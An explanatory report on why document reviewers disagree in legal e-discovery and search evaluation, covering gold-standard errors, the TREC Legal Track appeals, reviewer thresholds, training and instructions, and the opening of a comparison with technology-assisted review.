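If the gold standard contains errors, a reviewer's measured accuracy will usually be too low. Suppose the reviewer is right with probability *p*, the standard is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with two possible answers,

measured agreement = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

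If a reviewer and the expert who sets the standard each judge relevance with 90% accuracy, and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of documents. Even a perfect reviewer would score only 90% against the expert's answers. An AI developer who screens labellers against its own staff's answers has the same problem, and could reject good candidates because of the staff's mistakes.

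The formula assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the errors in the standard. If both were wrong on the same 10% of documents, they would agree on every document. If each were wrong on a different 10%, they would agree on 80%.

With three independent reviews, one can estimate each reviewer's accuracy without a gold standard. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a general method for doing this. It starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each reviewer makes each kind of error. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

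In the simplest case, each reviewer has one error rate that applies equally to responsive and non-responsive documents. The accuracies then follow directly from the three agreement rates. Define each reviewer's skill *s* as 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a coin flipper has a skill of 0 and a perfect reviewer has a skill of 1. The formula above becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = *s*₁ × *s*₂

For the Verizon reviews, the left-hand side is 0.405 for Teams A and B, 0.512 for Team A and the original attorneys, and 0.440 for Team B and the original attorneys. To isolate Team A's skill, multiply the two figures that involve Team A and divide by the third:

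*s*² = (0.405 × 0.512) / 0.440 = 0.471

Team A's skill is therefore about 0.69 and its accuracy about 84%. The same method gives 80% for Team B and 87% for the original attorneys, so the original attorneys appear to be the most accurate of the three.

But the equal-error assumption can't be right here. If the original attorneys were 87% accurate on both kinds of document, they would have wrongly marked about 13% of the non-responsive ones responsive. They would then have marked at least 12.7% of the sample responsive, even if it contained no responsive documents. They marked only 9.8%, which under this assumption would require the share of responsive documents to be about minus 4%.

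When prevalence is low, a cautious reviewer can miss most of the responsive documents and still be right about nearly everything else. A single accuracy figure hides this. The full Dawid and Skene method allows each reviewer two error rates, one for each kind of document. With three reviewers, that makes six error rates plus the prevalence, and the Verizon counts provide just enough information to solve for all seven:

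| | Accuracy with equal error rates | Accuracy with separate error rates | Recall with separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 84% | 82% | 62% |
| Team B | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Original attorneys | 87% | 80% | 30% |

This version puts prevalence at 24%. The original attorneys lose their lead and appear to have missed 70% of the responsive documents.

These estimates are at least possible, but they still assume that the reviewers make independent errors, and no information is left to test that assumption. Teams A and B worked for the same company on the same project. If both misread the request in the same way, the method would treat their shared reading as the truth and count the original attorneys' disagreements as errors. Ambiguous documents cause the same problem because they are likely to mislead several reviewers at once. A lawyer with authority over the request would still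 have to decide which reading was right, ideally after seeing some documents on which the teams agreed.

### When rankings survive

Someone choosing between two search systems only needs to know which is better, not their exact scores. In Voorhees's study, changing the assessor changed the systems' scores but left their rankings much the same. Oard and colleagues describe the early TREC studies as reassuring on this point.

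The agreement formula suggests why. If the standard is 90% accurate and its errors are independent of the systems' errors, a system that is 95% accurate scores 86% and one that is 85% accurate scores 78%. Both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the better system is still ahead. Averaging over many requests, as Voorhees did with 49 topics, also limits the effect of one assessor's unusual reading.

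The absolute scores are much harder to interpret. Grossman and Cormack quote Voorhees's estimate that disagreement between assessors limits a search system's measured scores to about 65% precision at 65% recall. A system with those scores might be making many mistakes, or it might be about as good as another person.

The 2008 appeals fit this pattern, since they changed F1 scores substantially without changing the order of the teams on any request. But H5 won the cigarette marketing request by more than 30 points, so the appeals were unlikely to change who came first. The order was less stable for precision, where the teams were closer together. Based on the sample counts, the University of Pittsburgh's precision was about 70% before the appeals, compared with 64% for H5. After the appeals, H5 was slightly ahead, with 81% to Pittsburgh's 80%.

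The choice of which documents to judge can also distort the rankings of systems. In many TREC experiments, assessors judge mainly documents that the participating systems ranked highly, and the rest count as irrelevant. A new kind of system may then get no credit for relevant documents that the others missed. Oard and colleagues cite a study that found this kind of bias against one class of systems in a collection of more than a million documents.

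A system can also gain an unfair advantage by making the same mistakes as the standard. Suppose again that the standard is wrong on 10% of documents. A system that is 95% accurate, with independent errors, will score 86%. Another system repeats all the standard's mistakes and makes its own on another 5% of documents. It is only 85% accurate, but it will score 95%. This could happen if the second system learned from the same people who supplied the gold standard.

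## Are the disagreements mistakes or differences of opinion?

A more careful process should catch a reviewer's mistake, but when two reviewers each hold a reasonable opinion about a document, a senior lawyer's ruling just picks one of them. According to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), it matters a lot whether mistakes or differences of opinion are more common. If legal relevance isn't inherently fuzzy, researchers should be able to fix most problems with their gold standards by guarding against human error.

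Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, tested two explanations for the codes that the authorities overturned in 2009. One was that it's often unclear whether a document fits the definition of responsive, and the other was human error. Grossman and Cormack expected to find mostly unclear cases, as did many people at that year's TREC workshop.

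Grossman and Cormack first used a game to show that people can disagree about a plain fact. Eleven players, nearly all of them well-known lawyers or judges in the field, judged without a ruler which of 25 drawings of the letter T were taller than they were wide. They gave nine different sets of answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. Every T had a right answer, because its height and width differed by more than 5%. The game can't show that responsiveness is a fact in the way height is, so Grossman and Cormack went back to the documents.

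### Rereading the overturned codes

The authorities had overturned 2,652 first-pass codes on appeal. For each request, Grossman and Cormack randomly sampled 50 documents whose code had been changed to "responsive" and 50 whose code had been changed to "not responsive", or took all of them if there were fewer. This gave them 623 documents. One of the two read each document alongside the request and the authority's written guidelines, and judged it clearly responsive, clearly not responsive or arguable, meaning that informed, reasonable people might disagree.

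| Authority's ruling | Authority clearly right | Arguable | Authority clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Not responsive | 89% | 3% | 8% |

Overall, they thought the authority was clearly right on nearly 90% of the documents. They found about 5% arguable, and thought the authority was clearly wrong and the first-pass reviewer right on roughly another 5%. They concluded that simple human error explained the vast majority of the disagreements.

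The sample gives most requests equal weight, but one request, about energy schedules and bids, produced 932 of the 2,652 reversals. Weighting each group by its number of reversals changes the results little. The authority is then clearly right on 88% of the documents and clearly wrong on 8%, and the other 4% are arguable.

Two emails from the Grossman and Cormack workshop paper illustrate what they counted as clear mistakes. In one, the writer says, "I'll be shredding 'till 11am", and a contract attorney coded it as not responsive to the request about destroying documents. The other reads, "You owe $80 for fantasy football. When can you pay?", and a contract attorney coded it as not responsive to a request that mentions fantasy football by name. An email with a joke about "that manly Monday night Football" is arguable, because the guidelines excluded jokes about football unless they referred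 to a specific player, team or game, and it's hard to say whether this one does.

The shredding email may be less clear than they thought. The writer doesn't say what was being shredded, and a reader could take the email for a joke or slang. It's much harder to justify rejecting the fantasy football email.

### Slips and misread guidelines

In an earlier study, the same two researchers classified 211 documents from the shredding and football requests. First-pass reviewers had rejected all of them, but a participating team (H5 or the University of Waterloo) had chosen them and the authority had ruled them responsive.

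| Why the reviewer was wrong | Documents | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on any reasonable reading of the request | 137 | 65% | The fantasy football debt |
| Reasonable from the request alone, but contrary to the guidelines | 67 | 32% | An automatic warning that a mailbox is nearly full |
| Arguable even with the guidelines | 7 | 3% | A question about where to store original guarantees |

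(The published shares for the last two rows are 31% and 4%, but the counts work out to 32% and 3%.)

The mailbox warning advises the user to delete items that are no longer needed, so the authority counted it as a document about deletion. Many lawyers wouldn't read the request that way. The reviewers had guidelines that settled the question, so rejecting the warning was a mistake, but without those guidelines it would have been a reasonable difference of opinion.

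The 2012 study doesn't separate these two kinds of mistake. It counts a document as clearly responsive if the request and the guidelines together leave no reasonable doubt. The figure of nearly 90% therefore measures how often the answer was clear once a senior lawyer had explained the request, not how often two senior lawyers would have explained it the same way.

Prism Legal's *Understanding the TREC Study and Making It More Useful* asks what it would mean if two software methods each matched a different authority and their results differed by 20%. The 20% is only an illustration. TREC assigned one authority to each request, so its results can't show how much two authorities would differ.

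### Who judged, and which documents

Neither researcher was neutral. Grossman had been the authority for the shredding request, and Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry. According to counts published by Hedin and colleagues, Waterloo had asked for 1,336 of the 2,652 reversals, so judging about half of the reversals partly meant judging whether Cormack's own team had been right to appeal. Both researchers also knew that an authority had overturned every code in the sample, and the paper doesn't mention hiding the authority's answer from whoever reread the document. They acknowledge that they were not independent, and they published the documents so that others could check their judgments.

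Researchers disagree about how the choice of documents affected the result. Grossman and Cormack argue that it favored controversial documents, because TREC sampled heavily where the teams' answers conflicted and teams appealed only codes they disagreed with. Webber, Chandar and Carterette (2012), in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, think the sample is biased the other way. In their view, teams appealed only codes they felt were inarguable errors, so the debatable documents never reached the authority.

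Grossman and Cormack left out the 324 failed appeals, and many of those documents might be arguable. But even if all 324 were, the published counts imply that only about 15% of the appealed documents would be arguable.

Many more conflicts never went to appeal, but two teams each appealed nearly all of their conflicts on one request. H5 appealed 234 of its 240 conflicts on the shredding request and won 200. Waterloo appealed 473 of its 497 conflicts on a request about prepaid commodity deals and won 462. These teams can't have chosen only the easiest cases. On these requests, the authorities still sided with H5 on 83% of all its conflicts and with Waterloo on 93%.

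This makes it unlikely that selective appeals explain the whole result. However, H5 and Waterloo had the best scores on these requests, so they probably understood the authority's reading better than most. A disagreement between such a team and a first-pass reviewer is more likely to involve a mistake than a disagreement between two ordinary reviewers.

### What "95% accurate" leaves out

Grossman and Cormack dropped their estimate of 95% accuracy from the 2012 version. Apart from its reliance on unchallenged codes, the estimate hides how often reviewers went wrong on responsive documents, which were rare. These are the 2012 counts:

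| | Finally responsive | Finally not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass: responsive | 3,834 | 1,552 | 5,386 |
| First pass: not responsive | 1,100 | 40,813 | 41,913 |
| Total | 4,934 | 42,365 | 47,299 |

(In the workshop paper, the appeals for the two kinds of code add up to 2,970, six fewer than the stated total of 2,976.)

The first-pass codes matched the final answers 94% of the time, but a reviewer who marked every document "not responsive" without reading it would have matched them 90% of the time. The authorities reversed 29% of the first-pass "responsive" codes, and the first-pass reviewers missed 22% of the documents that were finally judged responsive.

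TREC's sampling favored documents that the teams had chosen, so the error rates for the whole collection could be quite different.

### The authority's second look

Cormack checked 100 of Grossman's rulings on the shredding request. He thought 90 were clearly right, nine were arguable and one was clearly wrong. Grossman then judged the other ten documents again, in random order and without seeing any of the earlier codes. This time she could also answer "arguable", which had not been an option in 2009.

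| Grossman's first ruling | Repeated | Reversed | Changed to "arguable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive (5 documents) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Not responsive (5 documents) | 1 | 3 | 1 |

She clearly repeated only five of the ten rulings, but these were the most doubtful of the 100. If she had repeated the other 90, her consistency would have been 95%.

In all three reversals, Grossman had overruled a first-pass reviewer who coded the document "responsive", and later agreed with that reviewer. She may simply have been more inclusive the second time, although ten documents are too few to be sure.

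The retest also raises a doubt about the "arguable" category. Cormack called nine of the ten documents arguable, while Grossman called only two arguable, and they agreed on only one. They never disagreed so far that one said "clearly responsive" and the other "clearly not responsive". But if two experts who designed the categories together can't agree on which documents are arguable, the overall figure of 5% could depend a good deal on who judged the documents. Grossman didn't reread the 90 documents that Cormack found clear, and she might have found some of those arguable too.

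### Documents near the line

Webber, Chandar and Carterette give a reason to think borderline documents matter more than the 2009 appeals suggest. They used general search experiments, including the one Voorhees studied, in which a second assessor had judged some of the same documents as the first. They checked how highly a range of search systems had ranked each document.

The second assessor nearly always agreed when the first called a highly ranked document relevant, but disagreed about half the time when the first called a low-ranked document relevant. When the first judged a low-ranked document not relevant, the second usually agreed, but the second was very likely to disagree about the few highly ranked documents that the first had rejected. The strength of this pattern varied a lot between topics.

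Careless slips could produce part of this pattern even if they affect all kinds of documents equally. Suppose only 1% of low-ranked documents are relevant and every assessor makes a random slip on 1% of documents. Out of 10,000 low-ranked documents, the first assessor would correctly mark 99 as relevant and wrongly mark another 99. A second assessor would then reject about half of these 198 documents, much as the study found.

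It's harder to explain the disagreements about highly ranked documents as slips. At the same 1% slip rate, a second assessor would overturn most of the "not relevant" judgments only if more than 99% of these documents were relevant. So differences of opinion or threshold probably contribute, but the study can't show how much.

The topic authorities described both mistakes and unclear cases. In a joint statement that Grossman prepared for the TREC Legal Track, the seven authorities from 2009 said that the first-pass codes included "many flagrant errors". They also said that their own view of relevance became more precise as the review went on, especially when a team asked about specific documents. They wanted teams to ask more about gray areas and complained that some appeals relied on black-and-white rules that left out later refinements.

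A reviewer could therefore follow the authority's early guidance correctly and still give the wrong answer. Legal strategy also affects how lawyers read a request, and a lawyer might reasonably read the same one more broadly in a different case or against a different opponent. Whether a borderline document counts as responsive can then change, even though nobody has misread it.

### How thresholds create disagreement

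OrcaTec's *Optimal document decisioning* (2011), a blog post by Roitblat, applies signal detection theory to document review. In a typical hearing test, a listener says whether a faint tone was present. The answer depends on how well the listener can hear the tone (*sensitivity*) and how willing the listener is to say "yes" when unsure (*bias*). A listener who earns a dollar for each tone heard and loses 50 cents for each mistake will say "yes" more often than one who earns 50 cents and loses a dollar.

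Document reviewers also differ in both sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell responsive documents from the rest, and bias is the reviewer's threshold for calling a document responsive. Reviewers tend to say "responsive" more often if they expect many responsive documents, or if they think missing one is worse than handing over too many.

The standard measure of sensitivity, *d*′, separates the two:

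*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the same as recall, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-responsive documents that the reviewer marks responsive. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who is guessing has a *d*′ of 0. In this invented example, two reviewers have the same sensitivity but different thresholds, and 10% of the documents are responsive:

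| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (recall) | 50% | 84% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 16% |
| *d*′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Precision | 71% | 37% |
| F1 | 59% | 51% |

A company that chose reviewers by recall would hire the lenient one, and a company that chose by F1 would hire the strict one, although the two are equally good at telling documents apart. Roitblat argues that a company should therefore measure sensitivity and threshold separately. He thinks sensitivity may be hard to improve, while a threshold is easy to change by asking the reviewer to be more or less lenient.

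Thresholds alone can produce a lot of disagreement. Imagine two reviewers who would rank 1,000 documents in exactly the same order, from most to least responsive. One marks the top 10% responsive and the other marks the top 25%. They agree on the first 100 documents and the last 750, and disagree on the 150 in between:

- Raw agreement = 850 / 1,000 = 85%
- Overlap = 100 / 250 = 40%
- Kappa = (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5

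These two reviewers have an overlap of 40% and a kappa of 0.5, which are typical of studies of legal review, yet they agree completely about which documents are more responsive than others.

The players in the Tall T's game also had very different thresholds. One player picked 22 of the 25 letters, including all nine that really were taller, while two players picked none.

In the trial with seven review teams, different thresholds could explain nearly all the disagreement between the strictest team and the most inclusive one. The strictest team marked 23% of document families as responsive and the most inclusive marked 54%, so they had to disagree on at least 31%. They disagreed on 34%, which means the inclusive team also accepted nearly everything the strict team chose. We can't tell from the counts whether the inclusive team had a lower threshold or thought the request covered more subjects.

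Thresholds explain much less of the disagreement in the Verizon study. According to Roitblat, Team B was more willing than Team A to call a document responsive, but the teams didn't differ significantly in sensitivity, the ability to tell responsive documents from unresponsive ones. Both teams marked similar shares of documents as responsive, so asking Team B to be stricter would have left most of the disagreement in place. Teams with equal sensitivity can still make mistakes on different documents.

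### Four causes

The evidence points to four causes of disagreement. A second look at the disputed documents can help to tell them apart.

| Cause | Example | What a second look would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | Rejecting the email about a fantasy football debt | The same reviewer corrects the answer without any new guidance |
| A misread rule | Rejecting automatic mailbox warnings that the guidelines include | The reviewer gives the same answer again until someone explains the rule |
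| A different threshold | Marking the top 25% of documents instead of the top 10% | One reviewer's choices include nearly all of the other's |
| Real ambiguity | An email about deleting spare copies of a credit approval list | Even the authority hesitates or changes her mind |

The last example comes from Grossman's retest. She first ruled that the email was not responsive and later decided that it was.

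Mistakes and differences of opinion can overlap. A tired reviewer is more likely to miss a passing mention of shredding than a long discussion of it, so mistakes may also be more common with borderline documents. If a reviewer rejected a document because the evidence seemed too weak, but the guidelines clearly included it, Grossman and Cormack would have counted that as an error in both of their studies. Some of what they call human error may therefore be disagreement about how much evidence is enough.

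In 2009, authorities overturned codes mainly because reviewers had made slips or misread the rules, but the mix of causes could differ when two ordinary reviewers disagree. Webber, Chandar and Carterette wrote in 2012 that nobody knew how much disagreement came from inattention, different ideas of relevance or different thresholds.

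## Do legal training, fuller instructions or fewer reviewers help?

A law firm can try to make document review more consistent by hiring reviewers with more legal training, giving them fuller instructions or using fewer of them. Researchers have tested all three, often with only a few participants. The evidence that training and instructions help is weaker than many lawyers would expect.

### Law students and library students

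In *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users’ Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery*, Wang (2011) compared four law students with four library-science students. The law students had worked in law firms or attorneys' offices, while the library students had no legal experience and knew little or nothing about discovery. All eight judged the same 100 documents for each of four TREC requests, using the guidelines TREC had given its reviewers. Half the documents were responsive according to TREC's final codes.

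| | Law students | Library students |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents judged correctly | 65% | 65% |
| Non-responsive documents judged correctly | 88% | 82% |
| All documents judged correctly | 77% | 73% |
| Documents per hour | 30.5 | 26.8 |

The differences within each group were much larger. Recall ranged from 26% to 88%, depending on the person and the request, and speed ranged from 13 to 83 documents an hour. Law students had both the highest and the lowest figures for recall and for speed. Wang found no reliable link between speed and accuracy. On most requests, a law student and a library student agreed about as well as two students from the same group, usually with a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60.

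Wang concludes that firms could recruit reviewers without much legal expertise, especially if guidelines and a topic authority are available. But the six-point gap between the law students and the library students on non-responsive documents would matter more in a real collection. If 100 of 1,000 documents were responsive, both groups would find 65 of them, but the law students would also wrongly mark 108 non-responsive documents as responsive, and the library students 162. Precision would be 38% for the law students and 29% for the library students. With four people in each group, the gap could easily be due to chance.

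Wang also quotes an earlier study by Efthimiadis and Hotchkiss, which concluded that legal training mattered little for writing search queries but was "critical" for judging relevance in a legal proceeding. That study was qualitative, so it includes no estimate of how large the difference was.

Experience made little difference in due diligence either, where lawyers read a company's contracts for risks before a deal. Roegiest and McNulty (2019), in *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, asked nine legal professionals to highlight five kinds of clause in 50 short contracts. Four had substantial due diligence experience and five had less. Average kappa was 0.77 between pairs of experienced reviewers and 0.74 between pairs of less experienced ones. Both groups had a kappa of 0.67 with one of the researchers, who had reviewed the contracts without the restrictions placed on the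 others.

These kappas are much higher than is usual in discovery, but the task was also easier to agree on. A term like "change of control" has a fairly precise legal meaning, and all nine participants worked for the same software company and knew its definitions. Any overlap between two highlighted passages counted as agreement. Roegiest and McNulty call their figures optimistic and expect more disagreement between people from different institutions. The study included no complete novices, so it can't show how untrained readers would do.

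### Knowing what the request is for

Legal training doesn't tell a reviewer what a particular senior lawyer wants. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) tried to separate general expertise from this kind of inside knowledge by comparing experts who had written the search topics, experts who had not, and people who were neither experts nor topic writers. Agreement between the three groups was low, and replacing one group's judgments with another's slightly but consistently changed the scores and rankings of search systems. The researchers preferred the topic writers as judges and warned that the non-experts might not be adequate substitutes.

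The next year, the experiment had to use outside judges for questions that people had emailed to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. According to *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* (2008), outsiders needed more information for their judgments to be comparable to those of CSIRO staff, so the organizers showed them the agency's final response as well as the original email.

Even the person who wrote the question can miss relevant material. For *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (2023), Sakai, Tao and colleagues wrote 50 web search topics and judged the results themselves. A university student and a professional labeller also judged the same pages for each topic. On half of the topics, the researchers then reread 218 pages that they had rejected but both outsiders had accepted, with at least one calling the page highly relevant.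 They decided that 47% of these pages were relevant after all. They knew why they were rereading the pages, which may have made them more generous, but in their notes they often admitted to a simple oversight.

The two groups of outsiders also differed. The professional labellers took about 41 seconds per page and the students about 21. On one common measure, the ranking of search systems based on the professionals' labels had a correlation of 0.74 with the ranking based on the topic writers' labels, compared with 0.49 for the students. With only 18 systems, this difference is uncertain. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the motivation and training of outside judges may matter more than the fact that they did not write the topic.

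### One sentence or five pages

If outsiders lack inside knowledge, writing it down ought to help. Webber tested this with the shredding request and its five-page guide, and the results appeared in *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (Webber, Toth and Desamito, 2012). The reviewers were two final-year high-school students, Bryan Toth and Marjorie Desamito, who became co-authors. They judged about 234 documents using only the one-sentence request and about the same number using the guide.

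| Kappa | Request only | Five-page guide |
|---|---|---|
| Toth and Desamito | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Toth and the authority | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Desamito and the authority | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The guide made no significant difference to any of these kappas. But Webber designed the experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.23, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with the kappa between the two students having changed by anything from a loss of about 0.15 to a gain of about 0.16. The experiment also covered only one request, one guide and two reviewers.

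Webber offers two possible explanations. It may be impossible to fully write down an idea of relevance, or people may be unable to keep so many instructions in mind. TREC's official reviewers had the same guide and still rejected documents it plainly covered, such as the mailbox warnings.

Instructions may help more when reviewers start with almost nothing. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had eight search researchers judge part of a popular benchmark again. Its queries are short and come with no description of what the anonymous searcher wanted, and the judges' expertise in search technology couldn't make up for that. Overlap was only 15%. The paper lists 36% for Voorhees's study, lower than the 42% to 49% reported for pairs of her assessors, so the 15% may not be comparable with the pairwise figures. The judges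 also had to choose between four grades of relevance, which may have increased disagreement.

Sakai and colleagues describe a 2008 web search study in which short statements of the searcher's intent, written by experts, improved non-experts' labels. A few sentences about purpose may therefore help reviewers more than several pages of detailed rules, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

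### Did the high-school students beat the professionals?

The official reviewers for the shredding request were professionals with legal training, but their kappa with the authority was only 0.32. The students used the same guide and reached 0.56 and 0.64. Webber takes this as evidence against the view that only people with legal training can review documents.

The comparison isn't a fair one, because the 0.32 covers all the documents the official reviewers judged, while Webber chose the students' documents so that half were responsive. That difference in prevalence alone could produce a gap of about this size. Suppose a reviewer judges 80% of responsive documents and 80% of non-responsive ones correctly:

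| Share of documents that are responsive | Raw agreement with the authority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.35 |
| 5% | 80% | 0.22 |

Across the whole 2009 experiment, about 10% of the judged documents were responsive according to the final judgments. The same reviewer could therefore get results like the students' on one sample and like the professionals' on the other.

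Scoring the professionals on the students' documents wouldn't solve the problem, because the professionals would do terribly on a sample made up largely of their known mistakes. About 80% of the students' documents came from appeals, and the authority had overturned most of the official codes that teams appealed. The students' results still show that two people without legal training could agree fairly well with a senior lawyer on this request, even on documents that were probably harder than average.

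Wang's study also suggests that documents are harder to code correctly if the authority overturned their first code on appeal. All eight students were less accurate on these documents than on the others. If the original reviewers had only made random mistakes, new readers should have coded these documents as accurately as the rest.

### When reviewers work together

At the end of Webber's experiment, Toth and Desamito reread both batches together. Their kappa with each other rose to 0.99 on the first batch and 0.95 on the second, but their agreement with the authority changed much less:

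| Kappa with the authority | Alone | After joint review |
|---|---|---|
| Desamito, first batch | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Toth, first batch | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Desamito, second batch | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Toth, second batch | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Only Desamito's improvement from the first result was statistically significant. Webber suggests that Desamito may have been drawn toward Toth's view of the request. The first batch fits this explanation well, since both students finished close to where Toth had started. If she simply deferred to him, the discussion added nothing to his answers. Both students improved on the second batch, so they may have caught a few of each other's mistakes, but Toth's gain was too small to confirm this.

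In a trial run on another request, the students consulted each other about what should count as relevant. Their kappa with each other was 0.33, up from 0.23 when they used the request alone, but their kappas with the authority were lower, at 0.22 instead of 0.56 for Desamito and 0.33 instead of 0.42 for Toth. Reviewers who consult each other can end up agreeing on the wrong answer, though the samples here had only about 80 documents each and none of these differences was clearly significant.

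Webber also reports a 2002 study by Sormunen in which the assessors coordinated much more closely. Six master's students in information science judged 2,772 TREC documents over six months. They began with a trial set and corrections, and met regularly. Their kappa was 0.69, compared with 0.45 to 0.51 for Voorhees's assessors. Their positive agreement was 0.83, which corresponds to an overlap of about 71%. No separate group judged the same documents without meetings, so it's hard to know how much the coordination contributed.

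Sormunen's students were also stricter than the people who had written the topics. Sakai and colleagues recount that these original assessors had accepted many documents the students thought were only marginally relevant. A well-coordinated team can be consistent and still be stricter than its client wants.

### One expert, two reviews

A single reviewer can still be inconsistent. Ralph Losey, a lawyer who specializes in employment cases and electronic discovery, searched the same 699,082 Enron emails and attachments twice, in 2012 and again about seven months later. Both times he looked for documents about employees who lost their jobs involuntarily. He spent about 52 hours on each review and avoided looking at his earlier codes during the second.

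He marked 661 documents relevant the first time and 579 the second, with 285 in common, an overlap of 30%. Most of this difference came from how he searched. In the first review he combined keyword searches with software that ranked documents, and in the second he relied on the software's rankings. He marked 670 documents relevant in only one review, and had individually read just 156 of them in the other.

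His judgments were much more consistent on documents he read both times. After removing duplicates, he marked 211 relevant in both reviews and changed his mind about 63, an overlap of 77%. With duplicates included, the overlap would be about 65%. Both figures are well above the usual overlap between different reviewers. He recognized some of the documents, probably fewer than 100, which may have made him look slightly more consistent.

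Losey compares his 77% with 16% for the Verizon reviewers and 45% for Voorhees's assessors, and recommends using as few reviewers as possible, preferably a single expert. But his figure measures agreement with himself, while the others measure agreement between people. In a reply to his post, Voorhees agreed that fewer reviewers give more consistent judgments, as long as they all follow one person's idea of relevance. She rejected his suggestion that human error explained most of the disagreement in her study, saying that each of her assessors had applied their own idea of relevance. She added that the other side in a lawsuit would probably still disagree with some of the expert's decisions.

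On OrcaTec's blog, Roitblat argued that Losey's experiment couldn't show which search method was better, because Losey's own judgment was the only measure of relevance. If his standard became narrower, the second method would seem to find less. The counts show little sign of such narrowing, since Losey changed 32 documents from relevant to irrelevant and 31 the other way. But nobody checked whether the 211 documents he marked relevant both times really were.

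Losey concedes in *Less Is More* that someone with the wrong idea of relevance will be consistently wrong. For example, if voicemail transcripts made up a fifth of the responsive documents, an expert who mistakenly thought the request excluded them would miss that fifth every time. Several independent reviewers would be more likely to disagree about the transcripts, and somebody might then ask the senior lawyer.

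Roitblat describes a case in which the lead attorneys accepted only 30% of the documents that a professional team had marked responsive. This is a single case from a company that sold review software, but it shows what can happen when a team's standard differs from that of the lawyers it works for.

The argument for a single reviewer is strongest when that person has the authority to decide what the request means, since an outside expert can misread it. Even reviewers with that authority make mistakes and change their minds, as Grossman's retest and Sakai's rereading show, so a second person should check at least a sample of their decisions.

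### Whom to hire, and for which items

An authority usually can't read everything, so someone has to decide which items the authority reads. In *Mix and Match*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) combined judgments from NIST's trusted expert assessors with those of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They looked for the smallest share of expert judgments needed for the combined set to rank search systems almost as the experts' judgments alone did (a correlation of 0.9).

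The best method sent the topics with the most disagreement to experts first. Experts then needed to judge only 15% to 20% of the items in one collection, but 55% in another. The quality of the crowd probably explains much of the difference, since a majority vote of crowd workers matched the experts 80% of the time in the first collection and 65% in the second.

These are best-case figures, because Kutlu and colleagues used the experts' answers to identify the hardest topics. In a real project, the authority and the reviewers could judge the same small sample for each request to see which requests they disagree on most. Kutlu and colleagues also tried sending the highest-ranked documents to experts, but this beat choosing documents at random only in the collection with the better crowd. They aimed to rank search systems reliably, so many individual labels could still be wrong.

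Reviewers can help by flagging items they find hard. Wang's students were significantly less accurate on documents they called "difficult", but did about equally well on those they called "average" and "easy". However, they left many of the problem documents unflagged. Among 50 documents with overturned codes, the law students flagged only about one more than among 50 others, and the library students about four more. An authority who reads only the flagged items will therefore miss many errors, and also needs to sample the rest.

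For routine relevance decisions, there is little reason to hire reviewers by degree or years of experience. Individuals differ so much that it makes more sense to test candidates on documents the authority has already judged, scoring their accuracy on responsive and non-responsive documents separately. The people closest to the authority should handle decisions that depend on what the authority wants and the requests on which reviewers disagree most.

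Judging AI output can still require subject knowledge. Wang's students said that they had correctly judged many documents about an accounting standard without fully understanding them, because the guidelines included a list of key terms. That request's sample also contained no documents with overturned codes, which probably made it easier. Such a list can help someone recognize that a document is about accounting, but they would need to know accounting to check whether an AI system's answer to an accounting question is correct.

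## Does technology-assisted review beat people reading everything?

Even good reviewers need months to read a million documents, so lawyers have a strong reason to let software exclude most of them. The main studies comparing technology-assisted review (TAR) with full manual review predate the use of large language models as reviewers.

Technology-assisted review (TAR) covers several methods. In one, which lawyers often call predictive coding, people code a set of training documents as responsive or not, and a program finds which words and combinations of words go with the "responsive" code. The program then scores all the other documents, and the lawyers pick a cutoff score. In another, called continuous active learning, a person judges the documents the program ranks highest, the program updates its ranking, and the cycle repeats until few new responsive documents turn up. This method has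 no separate training stage.

It's hard to know when to stop searching. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, in which paralegals ran keyword searches for 51 document requests until they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20%. About 79% of what they retrieved was relevant, so they couldn't have told from the results how much they had missed.

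### Two teams at TREC 2009

Grossman and Cormack published the best-known comparison in 2011. They compared the results of two teams from the 2009 TREC experiment, the legal search company H5 and the University of Waterloo, with those of TREC's first-pass reviewers.

H5 relied on search queries that its staff designed with some help from software. They first defined in detail what counted as relevant. They then wrote many narrow queries, each of which might match only a few documents, nearly all of them relevant. They sampled the results, measured recall and precision, corrected the queries and repeated the process. H5 read 20,000 documents for the request about document destruction but declined to say how many hours this took.

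Waterloo used active learning on four requests:

1. The team ran ordinary searches and judged about 12,500 documents, at 22 seconds each.
2. A program originally developed to filter spam learned from these judgments and estimated how likely each remaining document was to be relevant. The team judged about 50,000 more documents, starting with the most likely, at three seconds each.
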